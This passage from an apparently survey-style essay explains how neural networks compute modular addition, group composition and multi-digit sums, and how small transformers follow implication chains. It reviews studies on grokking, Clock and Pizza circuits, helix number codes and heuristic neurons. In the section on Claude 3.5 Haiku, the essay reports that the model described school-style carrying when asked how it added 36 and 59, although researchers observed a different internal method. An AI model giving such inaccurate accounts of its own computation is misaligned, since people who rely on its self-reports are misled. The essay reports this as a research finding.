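Nanda and colleagues first found the frequencies in the embedding, where only six of the 56 possible ones had appreciable weight. Later layers used five of those. The map from the feed-forward layer to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the researchers found the coordinates of $a+b$, which explained between 93% and 98% of the variation. The network followed the formula closely but not exactly. For one direction, the two products in the cosine identity had coefficients of 44.6 and −43.6, whereas the identity requires them to be equal and opposite.

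The researchers then found that deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 feed-forward neurons with the formula that best described each one, and accuracy did not change. This is better evidence than the deletion in the binary addition model, which could have broken the network for unrelated reasons. If the hypothesis were wrong, it would be hard to explain why the network works as well or better with only the hypothesised parts left.

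The model learned this method long before its answers to unseen pairs improved. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but it failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured at each stage how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training data without them. In the first 1,400 passes, it memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, it relied increasingly on the five frequencies, although its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. That performance jumped in the final phase, as the network lost what it had memorised.

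The cause seems to be weight decay, a penalty during training that pushes all weights towards zero. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so the penalty shifts the network towards it once both fit the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes this as a competition between two circuits of different efficiency and reports that this explanation led to two further correct predictions. Networks without weight decay or a similar penalty did not make the jump in Nanda and colleagues' experiments, and the delay disappeared with enough data. This may be why Maltoni and Ferrara, who trained on three quarters of all pairs, saw no grokking in their binary models.

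### The Clock and the Pizza

A small change in architecture can change the procedure a model learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a one-layer transformer with $P=59$. One used ordinary attention. The other used constant attention, which always gave every position the same weight, so the attention layer could add the two embeddings but not multiply them. Both placed the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy.

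Zhong and colleagues named the method of the first version the Clock, and that of the second the Pizza. The Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. For 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.07), in the direction of 15 degrees. For 6 + 7, which also makes 1, the midpoint lies at 195 degrees. These are opposite ends of one line through the centre, and doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. Every possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, as if finding the right slice of a pizza. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for a feed-forward layer to compute:

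$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

The method cannot distinguish the sums of pairs that lie on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoints of (1, 7), (2, 8) and (3, 9) all fall on the centre, although the sums are 8, 10 and 12. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite ones still give midpoints so close to the centre that small errors matter. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the constant-attention network. When only one circle was left in its embedding, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular distances between $a$ and $b$. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to reach 100%.

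When Zhong and colleagues blended constant and ordinary attention in different proportions, networks switched from one method to the other at a fairly sharp boundary. Many networks used neither method. Among the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, only about a third had embeddings circular enough to meet the researchers' threshold. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers leave these arrangements largely unexplained.

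Two papers from 2025, by largely the same team, dispute that the networks learn different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to compute a sum from smaller remainders. On the clock, 10 and 3 leave remainders of 1 and 0 after division by 3, so their sum leaves 1. After division by 4 they leave 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so their sum again leaves 1. Only 1 o'clock leaves 1 in both cases. A circle with frequency 4 groups the hours by their remainder after division by 3, so 12, 3, 6 and 9 fall at the same point. A circle with frequency 3 groups them by their remainder after division by 4.

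When the modulus is a prime such as 59 or 113, numbers can't be grouped exactly by a smaller remainder, but a frequency can still group them approximately, as frequency 14 does for numbers 8 apart. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks combine a few of these rough groupings until one answer remains, which would make Clock and Pizza two implementations of the same strategy. They found neurons that fit this description in transformers and in networks without attention, with one to four layers, and showed that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. With a modulus of 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact groups.

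Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the input to the feed-forward neurons, where a Clock network should already have added the angles. In hundreds of trained networks, and in the models that Zhong and colleagues had published, they found the Pizza's disc of added embeddings for both kinds of attention.

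Their result weakens the claim that attention performs the multiplication, but it doesn't show that the two networks are the same throughout. In Zhong and colleagues' measurements, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between $a$ and $b$ in one network and only slightly in the other, so something in the later steps probably differs. The dispute doesn't affect most of Nanda and colleagues' account, since all sides accept the sines and cosines, the small number of frequencies and the final scoring. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds the same kind of features in a two-layer network without attention.

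### Algorithm or approximation

Nanda and colleagues call the procedure an algorithm, and their evidence implies a criterion for using that term. Researchers must be able to list the steps, find each one in the weights or activations, and replace the learned version with the exact formula without harming performance. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies a similar standard to networks that generate images. Under this standard, the network must multiply a factor from $a$ by a factor from $b$ to get terms that represent $a+b$, so periodic patterns somewhere in the network are not enough. The network with $P=113$ meets both standards.

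Maltoni and Ferrara accept these experiments but think the word "algorithm" should be used carefully, because the learned procedure is specific to one modulus. They would require a model to add correctly with a modulus that was not in its training data.

Nanda and colleagues' model could not be tested this way, because its prompts never mention the modulus and it has only 113 possible answers. A fair version of the test would include the modulus as a third number in the prompt, train on many moduli and test on others. A network might well pass while computing with sines and cosines, if it had learned to set the angles from the modulus. Conversely, a network that adds decimal numbers by carrying digits would fail if the base changed to eight, although carrying is a standard example of a symbolic procedure. The criterion therefore cannot separate rules from numerical methods.

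The mechanism has features of both symbolic rules and numerical approximation. It places its inputs in a continuous space and computes with fitted weights, which largely fits Encoding-Regression-Decoding. Yet it applies the same rotation to any pair of inputs, and one can predict its answers from the description "add the angles" without referring to nearby training examples. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats the rotation as a principle the network has learned, and contrasts it with a slide rule, which adds by laying lengths end to end.

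The difference from a slide rule also matters for the tests. With the five frequencies weighted equally, the embeddings of 0 and 8 are much closer together than those of 0 and 1, so the space is continuous without being a value space. If a researcher removed a block of consecutive numbers from training, as Maltoni and Ferrara did with their value square, the missing points would be scattered around the circles among the remaining ones. The network would probably do well on them, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it does not compute numerically.

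### Permutations as matrices

Modular addition operates on numbers, although the network has to learn this. Permutations are rearrangements of objects, and no rearrangement is larger than another. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways. Carrying out one permutation after another always gives a permutation, though the order usually matters. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of operation a group if one element changes nothing and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 permutations of five objects form the group $S_5$, and the integers modulo $P$ form a simpler group under addition.

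Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with a single hidden layer and no attention to compose two elements of a group. They propose that such networks use a representation, which assigns each element $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to composing elements. The network multiplies $\rho(a)$ by $\rho(b)$ to get $\rho(ab)$, then scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$. The trace is largest when $c=ab$, because then $abc^{-1}$ changes nothing. The trigonometric method for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos w_k(a+b-c)$.

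On $S_5$ the main network used two representations. One is a single number, 1 if an even number of swaps produces the permutation and −1 if an odd number does. The other uses 4×4 matrices, whose trace is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. In this second representation, a candidate's score is therefore the number of objects it puts where the correct answer puts them, minus one. The correct answer scores 4, and a candidate with two objects swapped scores 2.

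These two scores explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's 120 outputs, and removing the rest did not change the loss. The embeddings also consisted almost entirely of entries from the two representations. In other runs, networks used different representations or learned them in a different order, so Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the general method is universal but its details vary.

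### Permutations as memberships

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on $S_5$ and its six-object counterpart $S_6$, and came to a different conclusion. It found that the input permutations gave almost every neuron only a few distinct values. Permutations that gave the same value belonged to the same coset, a set of permutations that share a property, such as moving the object in position 5 to position 1.

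Suppose a neuron helps to determine whether two permutations combined move an object from position 5 to position 1. The first permutation moves the object from position 5 to some position $m$, and the second moves an object from some position $n$ to position 1. The combined permutation moves the object from 5 to 1 exactly when $m$ and $n$ are the same. In the paper's example, one input contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on $n$, and the other contributes the same values with the opposite sign depending on $m$. If the positions match, the contributions cancel. If $n$ is 2 and $m$ is 4, they add up to 4. A neuron outputs zero for a negative total, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect those mismatches. Both neurons output zero only when the positions match. Twenty-five such comparisons, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions, are enough to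 identify any permutation of five objects.

The two accounts predict nearly the same outputs, because counting the objects that a candidate puts in the right place gives the same ranking whether the network gets the count from a trace or from separate checks on each object. The embeddings also fit both accounts, since a value that depends only on $n$ is a weighted sum of entries in a permutation's matrix. The neurons support Stander and colleagues' account, which predicts that a neuron should respond to only five cases. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this, since an arbitrary mixture of matrix entries would usually take many different values across 120 permutations. Stander and colleagues' account therefore better describes how these networks compute, although Chughtai and colleagues' description of the outputs still holds.

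McCracken and colleagues see the cosets as a link to modular addition, where frequencies group numbers in a similar way. They conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they did not test the many groups between modular addition and permutation groups. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies theoretically whether networks discover the basic matrix representations of any finite group.

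Under either account, the networks use continuous quantities to solve a task made of unordered symbols. The labels 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 don't represent the size of a position, and the network uses them only to check whether two positions are the same. A person could describe this check as a rule about positions and predict every answer from it, even though the network carries it out by adding numbers. So a model need not use symbolic rules for logic just because letters, unlike numbers, have no magnitude. The group tasks do have an advantage over many logic tasks, because the result of combining two permutations never changes and the network can store what it needs in its weights. A logic puzzle may link the same letters differently in every prompt.

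## How pretrained models add numbers

Large language models learn to add while learning to predict text. Researchers have found that several pretrained models arrange numbers in circles. There is no obvious reason for them to do so, because most sums in the text do not wrap around like hours on a clock. Researchers have also found other representations of numbers in pretrained models, and they disagree about which ones the models use to add.

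### Four codes for a number

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) argue in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* that a model stores a number's size along a single direction in its internal vectors. Levy and Geva (2024) argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that a model stores each digit separately. In their account, the units, tens and hundreds places each have their own circle, with the digits 0 to 9 spaced evenly around it.

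Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, describe the code as a set of waves, or Fourier features. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, a wave of period 10 repeats with the last digit, and a wave with a period in the hundreds changes slowly enough to indicate rough size. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine a line with four circles. With one circle, the numbers would wind upwards like a spiral staircase, so they call the shape a helix:

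$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

The periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the fitted matrix $C$ maps the nine terms into the model's much longer vectors.

| Study | Models | What the vectors or outputs contain | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, Mistral-7B | Size, but fewer than half of the probe's estimates fall within 1% | Mistral-7B: a push along the size direction raised the answer in 73% of cases |
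| Levy and Geva | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | All digits, with 91% and 92% accuracy | Llama 3 8B: an edit to one digit had exactly the intended effect in 10–15% of cases |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2-XL after extra training on addition, GPT-J, Phi-2 | Waves with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 | GPT-2-XL: accuracy fell from 99.7% to 5.9% without slow waves and to 27.1% without fast ones |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | A line and four circles | GPT-J: the fitted helix had 86% of the effect of the real vector, with similar results in the other two |

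The claims about LLaMA-2, and about digits in Mistral 7B, are based only on probes. The evidence for waves in GPT-J and Phi-2 also comes only from observing what their layers output. Among the causal tests, one that only requires an edit to raise the answer is much easier to pass than one that requires the edit to produce a particular number.

The correlations Zhu and colleagues report are less informative than they look, because they trained their probes to predict the logarithms of numbers with two to ten digits. If the numbers of each length were spread evenly, a probe that detected only the number of digits would account for about 99% of the variation in the logarithms. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe did give numbers of the same length nearly the same estimate. By layer 10, the estimates followed the true values closely, but they were not precise enough for exact addition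 at any layer.

Another of their experiments suggests that Mistral-7B, which reads numbers one digit at a time, does not use the value code for its inputs. They gave it 5678 + 1234 and replaced the vector at the 7 with the vector from the same position in 9999 + 1234. The answer changed from 6912 to 6932, as if the first number had become 5698. But the vector at that position also encodes the value of all the digits so far, which is 567 in the first prompt and 999 in the second. If the model had used this value, it would have treated the first number as 9998 and answered 11,232. The 73% success rate comes from edits at the last position of the text, where the model prepares its answer. So Mistral-7B seems to process its operands as digits, even if it also encodes the size of the result.

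Finding digits in Llama 3 8B is more surprising because the model receives every number up to 999 as a single token, so nothing in the input splits 375 into 3, 7 and 5. When Levy and Geva tried their probes in other bases as a control, accuracy rarely exceeded 20%. A probe that read the whole number from a single circle recovered it less than 1% of the time.

Levy and Geva tested whether the model uses these digits by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn a 7 into a 2 and the answer into 325. About half of the answers came close, for instance with the digit one away from its target. This standard is loose for the hundreds digit, where being one digit off makes the answer wrong by 100. But the edit also came close half the time for the units digit, where being one digit off is an error of only 1 after a shift of 5.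 A comparable edit to the linear value code hit its target in under 1% of cases. They conclude that the digit circles causally affect the answers, though the model may also hold other codes.

Kantamneni and Tegmark used a stricter method. They ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the vector for the first number with the helix's prediction for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The helix's prediction raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the different number's real vector. A vector built from the nine directions along which the vectors vary most raised it by only 6.13, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

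The four circles without the line scored 6.83, nearly as much as the full helix. GPT-J may still use size without the line, because the test used numbers from 0 to 99, which go round the circle of period 100 once. Numbers of similar size are therefore neighbours on that circle, except where 99 meets 0.

Much of the disagreement between the four accounts is therefore about how to describe overlapping codes. The helix's circle of period 10 is Levy and Geva's units circle. On their tens circle, a number's position changes only at each new ten, so 37 is three tenths of the way round. On the helix's circle of period 100, the position changes with every number, so 37 is 37 hundredths of the way round. The line in the helix is the size direction that Zhu and colleagues looked for. The helix is probably also incomplete, because it did worse than the nine statistical directions when GPT-J had to multiply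 by 1.5, divide by 5 or solve $x - a = 0$.

Levy and Geva, and also Kantamneni and Tegmark, suggest that models represent numbers with circles because circles tolerate noise. If a model stores only a number's size, a 1% error turns 120 into 121, but an error of 1% on a circle with ten positions is far too small to turn one digit into another.

### Rough size and remainder

A model that has both slow and fast waves can combine them. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the sum 15 + 93 in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that they had trained further on numbers up to 260. Waves of period 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 can all peak at the correct answer, 108, but they then also peak at 98 and 118, because 10 is a multiple of each period. A slow wave could not reliably separate 108 from 107 and 109, but the fast waves do that, so the slow wave only has to be accurate enough to favour 108 over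 98 and 118.

The computation develops in roughly this way from layer to layer. When the researchers converted the vectors between layers 20 and 30 into answers, few were correct but many were within ten of the right number. When they removed slow waves from the feed-forward layers, accuracy dropped to 35.9%, and the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but usually got the last digit right. When they removed fast waves from the attention layers, accuracy was 78.4% and the errors were smaller than 6. One would expect these two kinds of error if size and remainder were separate cues.

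The roles of the attention and feed-forward layers are less clearly separated. Removing the fast waves from the feed-forward layers alone lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, but removing them from both kinds of layer lowered it far more than removing them from attention alone. The feed-forward layers must therefore back up part of what attention does.

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights. This version reached only 94.4% accuracy, had no fast waves and was often wrong by exactly one. Among the large networks discussed here, it comes closest to the regressor that Maltoni and Ferrara described. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% from random weights, but it reached 100% in all five runs when the researchers gave it the pretrained model's number embeddings and kept them fixed.

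The two networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same task, but one approximated and the other was exact because their embeddings differed. The task alone therefore does not determine the strategy. What a model has learned about numbers from ordinary text can apparently determine how it adds.

### From two numbers to their sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds numbers by adding angles, as in the Clock method from modular addition. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices that represent the two numbers to the final position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into the answer.

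The researchers have fairly detailed evidence for this sequence. At some layers, the nine-term helix for $a+b$ reproduced the effect of the final position's vector better than 27 statistical directions did. Twenty of the 448 attention heads together produced 84% of the effect of all the heads. The model could still complete 80% of the sums with only about 1% of the feed-forward neurons active and the rest held at their average. The inputs to these neurons rose and fell with $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 or 100. When the researchers replaced these inputs with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance.

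Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the layers use the angle-addition identities to combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, but they could not isolate this calculation. This is a considerable gap, because a model that represents numbers as helices might well represent its answer as a helix however it computed it. The dispute over Clock and Pizza in much smaller networks involves the same uncertainty. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, although Llama was the most accurate at addition, at 98% against about 80%.

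### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, doubt that models use a single method for arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B on the four basic operations. To locate the circuit responsible for arithmetic, they ran a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's output with its output on an unrelated prompt, and measured how much the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed.

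In Llama 3 8B, six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. The most general of these heads each copied information from a single number or operator to the final position. The feed-forward layers then produced the answer at that position, where a probe could read it from layer 16 onwards. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit of heads and feed-forward layers with its average activity, the correct answer kept 96% of its relative score. In each of the later feed-forward layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) accounted for most of the layer's contribution to the answer.

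Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to different pairs of numbers. They sorted 91% of them into five types, and a neuron could belong to more than one:

- Range neurons respond when an input or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180.
- Modulo neurons respond to a particular remainder, for instance when the first number is even.
- Pattern neurons respond to digits in certain places, such as a 1 in the hundreds and a 2 in the units.
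- Identical-operand neurons respond when both numbers are the same.
- Multi-result neurons, which occur only in division, promote a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

Some neurons raise the scores of possible answers directly. Others respond to one of the two numbers and pass on a feature that later layers can use.

The correct answer to 226 − 68 is 158. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and promotes the numbers in that range. Suppose that a pattern neuron also promotes every number ending in 8, and a modulo neuron promotes every number that leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3. The numbers in the range that end in 8 are 158, 168 and 178. Of these, only 158 leaves a remainder of 2, so all three neurons promote it, and at most two promote any other number. None of the neurons has to be very precise or even reliable, provided that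 enough of them promote the correct answer.

To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type and compared prompts that fit the heuristic with prompts that did not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the prompts that fit, and by less on the others. They also deleted, for each prompt, the neurons whose heuristics should apply to it. This lowered accuracy much more than deleting the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply.

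The model's errors were harder to explain. Prompts it got wrong had, on average, more applicable heuristic neurons than prompts it got right, but slightly less total support for the correct answer. This suggests that the heuristics sometimes respond too weakly or promote the wrong numbers.

The mechanism also seems to develop gradually. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia from different stages of training and found that the final model's heuristic neurons accumulated over time. Deleting 25 relevant neurons per layer nearly eliminated correct answers at every stage. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, whereas in modular addition memorisation came first. However, they could only study Pythia once it was reasonably good at arithmetic.

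The word "heuristic" understates some of the difficulty. To respond to results that end in 8, a neuron must either get the last digit from an earlier component or work it out from the two inputs, and working it out takes a small modular subtraction. Waves of period 10 would provide the necessary information, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found such waves in the inputs of the important neurons in GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that follows $a+b$ with a period of 10 a pattern neuron for the result. The two studies probably describe many of the same neurons.

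Researchers still disagree about whether these neurons carry out one plan or many unrelated ones. The experiments do not settle this, because deleting neurons that respond strongly to certain sums should make the model worse at those sums under either account. The classification is also rather permissive. It includes many possible ranges, remainders and digit patterns, and a neuron qualifies if 60% of the prompts that activate it most strongly match one of them. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the categories and that another set might describe the model better.

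### Two paths to 95

A similar division appears in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the model computes 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One combines rough magnitudes to estimate the sum. The other handles only the last digits, with features that respond to a 6 and a 9 and promote answers ending in 5.

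If the rough path narrowed the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, for example, 95 would be the only one that ends in 5. The last-digit path works like an entry in an addition table and applies to any two numbers with these endings. Because the rough path estimates the size of the sum, the model can get the 9 in 95 right without carrying.

An answer of 85 when the correct sum is 95 looks like a forgotten carry, but a model that estimates the size of the sum and computes the last digit separately would also give 85 if its estimate were too low and its last digit correct. An error of exactly ten is therefore weak evidence for column addition, at least in models that receive whole numbers as tokens.

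When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the column addition taught in school, with a carried 1. This method is correct, but it differs from the one they had observed inside the model. Nothing in the model's training requires its explanation to match its method. The mismatch likely arose because the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add because this helped it predict the next token.

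The model also wrote the explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer, as steps written beforehand might have. In any case, a model's account of its own arithmetic is poor evidence of how it did the calculation.

### Symbols, word problems and code

Nearly all of these experiments used bare sums. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether the same neurons also work when the calculation is in a word problem or in Python code. Performance depends on the format, with Llama 3 8B getting 97% of the multiplications right in code, 75% as bare expressions and 65% in word problems.

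They ranked the neurons of three Llama 3 models separately for each format and looked for neurons that were important in all three formats. The overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer and shrank as they included less important ones. They then left the attention heads and early layers intact and fixed all neurons in the later layers, except the shared ones, at their average activity. When they took the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer from each format, the neurons common to all three formats were enough for nearly full performance on addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed more neurons.

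When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication, while copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that failures come from the circuit's state on a particular run.

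The repair supports the idea of a shared output stage, but it is weaker evidence of where the failure began. Many of the copied neurons directly promote the correct answer, so copying them partly amounts to inserting that answer. If an attention head had failed to deliver one of the numbers, the shared neurons would also have shown the wrong activity, and the repair would still have worked.

The neurons' roles also vary somewhat between formats. For addition in Llama 3 8B, 53.9% of the shared neurons that could be classified received exactly the same set of heuristic labels in all three formats, against about 5% expected by chance. For the other operations, 20% to 25% did. Partial agreement was much higher, so most neurons kept at least some of their roles across formats. A symbolic rule should apply in the same way however the problem is worded, and these neurons only approximate that.

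Number words may be a harder case than word problems. Tseng, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *StreetMath*, trained probes on five other models to detect whether a number is within one of a multiple of ten. The best probes for each model were 97% to almost 100% accurate with digits, but only 68% to 81% accurate with phrases such as "twenty three". Three in every ten numbers are within one of a multiple of ten, so a probe that always answered "no" would score 70%. For three of the models, the number-word probes had learned nothing useful. Levy and Geva report more encouraging evidence, though in different models, that their digit probes also work on number words.

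### When an estimate is enough

If models compute rough magnitudes anyway, they might stop there when nobody needs an exact answer. Tseng and colleagues tested this by asking models to estimate the answers to 1,000 everyday problems about shopping totals, discounts, taxes, unit prices and tips. Each problem had four options: the exact answer, an approximation within 20% of it, and two that were far off.

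All five models gave exact answers more often than good approximations. Dream-7B, which does not generate text in the usual token-by-token way, gave exact answers to all 1,000 problems. The precise counts for some of the others are uncertain because the paper's totals do not match its breakdown by topic. For example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct has 445 good approximations in one and 185 in the other. When models approximated, they typically calculated the exact value and then rounded it. Tseng and colleagues contrast this with people, who round first to save effort.

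These results concern what the models write and are not evidence against an internal estimate of size. When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses such an estimate as one part of computing the exact answer. Rounding first would save such a model little computation if it can produce the last digit in the same pass through its layers. The test format also favours exact answers, because a model that estimates a $12.20 tip as about $12 may still choose $12.20 if it is among the options.

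Tseng and colleagues suggest that exact and approximate arithmetic use largely separate parts of a model. As they removed more of each model's weights, scores on a standard set of school mathematics problems collapsed almost immediately, while scores on the estimation problems stayed stable or improved in most models. Some of that improvement could have come from damaged models starting to guess, because choosing at random among the four options would yield about 250 good approximations, more than most of the intact models managed. Guessing would not have helped on the school problems, which need several correct steps and offer no options.

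The internal evidence instead suggests that models combine cues, including the sum's last digit and an estimate of its size. Encoding-Regression-Decoding would have to estimate the sum to within half a unit, and column addition would have to get every carry right. A model that already has the last digit can find the exact sum from an estimate that is off by as much as four. The last-digit cue behaves like a rule, because it holds for any numbers with the same last digits, while the size estimate behaves like a numerical approximation. Most of the evidence for this combination comes from numbers below 1,000 that the model receives as single tokens. A model that receives each digit separately has input that is already split into columns, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that it might add differently.

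## Implication chains and tree paths in small models

For the logic half of their comparison, Maltoni and Ferrara studied two tasks. *Toward Mechanistic Explanation of Deductive Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) covers chains of implications between letters, and its 2026 revision, *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, adds paths through a tree. They trained small transformers from scratch, as they had for binary arithmetic, but this time most of the training outputs contained steps as well as answers.

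### Five implications and a query

The main example in the paper is the prompt `C>D,A>B,B>C,E>F,D>E|A>F`, which lists five true implications in shuffled order, followed by the question of whether A implies F. The correct output, `A>B,B>C,C>D,D>E,E>F-1`, puts the implications in order and ends with 1 for yes. If the prompt contained C>K instead of C>D, the chain from A would end at K, and the correct output would be `A>B,B>C,C>K,_>_,_>_-0`. Underscores fill the unused places. An answer counts as correct only if every character is right.

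A program generates the examples. To make a negative one, it draws seven different letters from a set of twenty, links the first six into a chain of five implications, and sets the query to whether the first letter implies the sixth. It then breaks the chain by replacing one of the ten letters in the implications with the seventh letter, and shuffles the implications. To make a positive example, it follows the same steps but then changes the second letter in the query to the one where the chain from the first letter now ends. Positive chains can therefore have any length from one to five.

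The number of possible negative examples is

$$\frac{20!}{13!}\times 10\times 5! = 468{,}840{,}960{,}000$$

The factors count the ordered choices of seven letters, the places where the seventh letter can go, and the orders of the five implications. The paper's main text gives about 469 billion as the total for positive and negative examples, but the derivation covers only the negative ones. Maltoni and Ferrara trained on 3,072 examples and tested on another 1,024, so a model that only stored its training set would have failed the test.

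To make the model easy to inspect, the researchers cut a six-layer nanoGPT down to two layers with one attention head each and removed the feed-forward layers. A single head needed more capacity, so they doubled the vector length to 128. The resulting model has 144,384 weights, about half as many as the nanoGPT in their arithmetic study.

This network solved nearly all training and test examples after a few hundred passes through the data. Only about 20% of runs reached this accuracy within 250 passes, compared with 80% for the full six-layer model. Maltoni and Ferrara analysed a few successful runs, which is reasonable for studying how a successful model solves the task, but the circuits they describe come from a minority of the small networks they trained.

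### One prompt through two layers

The prompt ends with a marker that opens the output. Attention copies the first letter of the query, A, to the marker's position, and the model writes A. It then writes ">", which always comes next.

The model has just written "A>" and now has to write B, a stage that Maltoni and Ferrara call rule completion. In layer 1, the attention head copies the first letter of every listed implication two places forward, to the position of the second letter, so the position of B in "A>B" holds both A and B. The same head copies the newly written A one place forward, to the position of the new ">". In layer 2, the head at this ">" matches the copied A to the A held at the position of B and retrieves B.

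An induction head does this by finding an earlier occurrence of a token and copying what followed it. This takes two layers because the model must first copy the letter it will search for to the position of the letter it will retrieve. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a one-layer transformer can do this kind of lookup only if its size (heads × vector length × numerical precision) grows in proportion to the number of links in the list, while a two-layer transformer can be far smaller. This limit shows why the two-layer solution is the natural one, though it hardly matters with only five implications.

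In the stage called rule chaining, the model has written "A>B" and a comma and must produce the first letter of the next implication. Layer 1 copies B one place forward, to the comma. Layer 2 matches that B against the first letters of the listed implications and retrieves the B that begins "B>C".

This search establishes whether the chain continues. If no implication starts with B, the model has to write an underscore. The search would otherwise look redundant, since the comma already holds B. This purpose is inferred from the task, because the worked example has a complete chain and doesn't show how the underscores arise.

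The search must also skip the B at the end of "A>B". The first letters occupy the same positions in every prompt, so the model can use position to distinguish them. Maltoni and Ferrara also found traces of a comma in the vectors at these positions, so the match may depend on the comma as well as the letter.

The two stages alternate until the model has written "E>F". For the final decision, attention copies F, the second letter of the query, to the position of the dash. Layer 2 then compares F with the second letter of each implication the model has written. For the first four, it reads that letter from the comma that follows the implication, where layer 1 has left a copy. Layer 2 finds a match in these written steps, so the model writes 1.

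### Reading queries, keys and values

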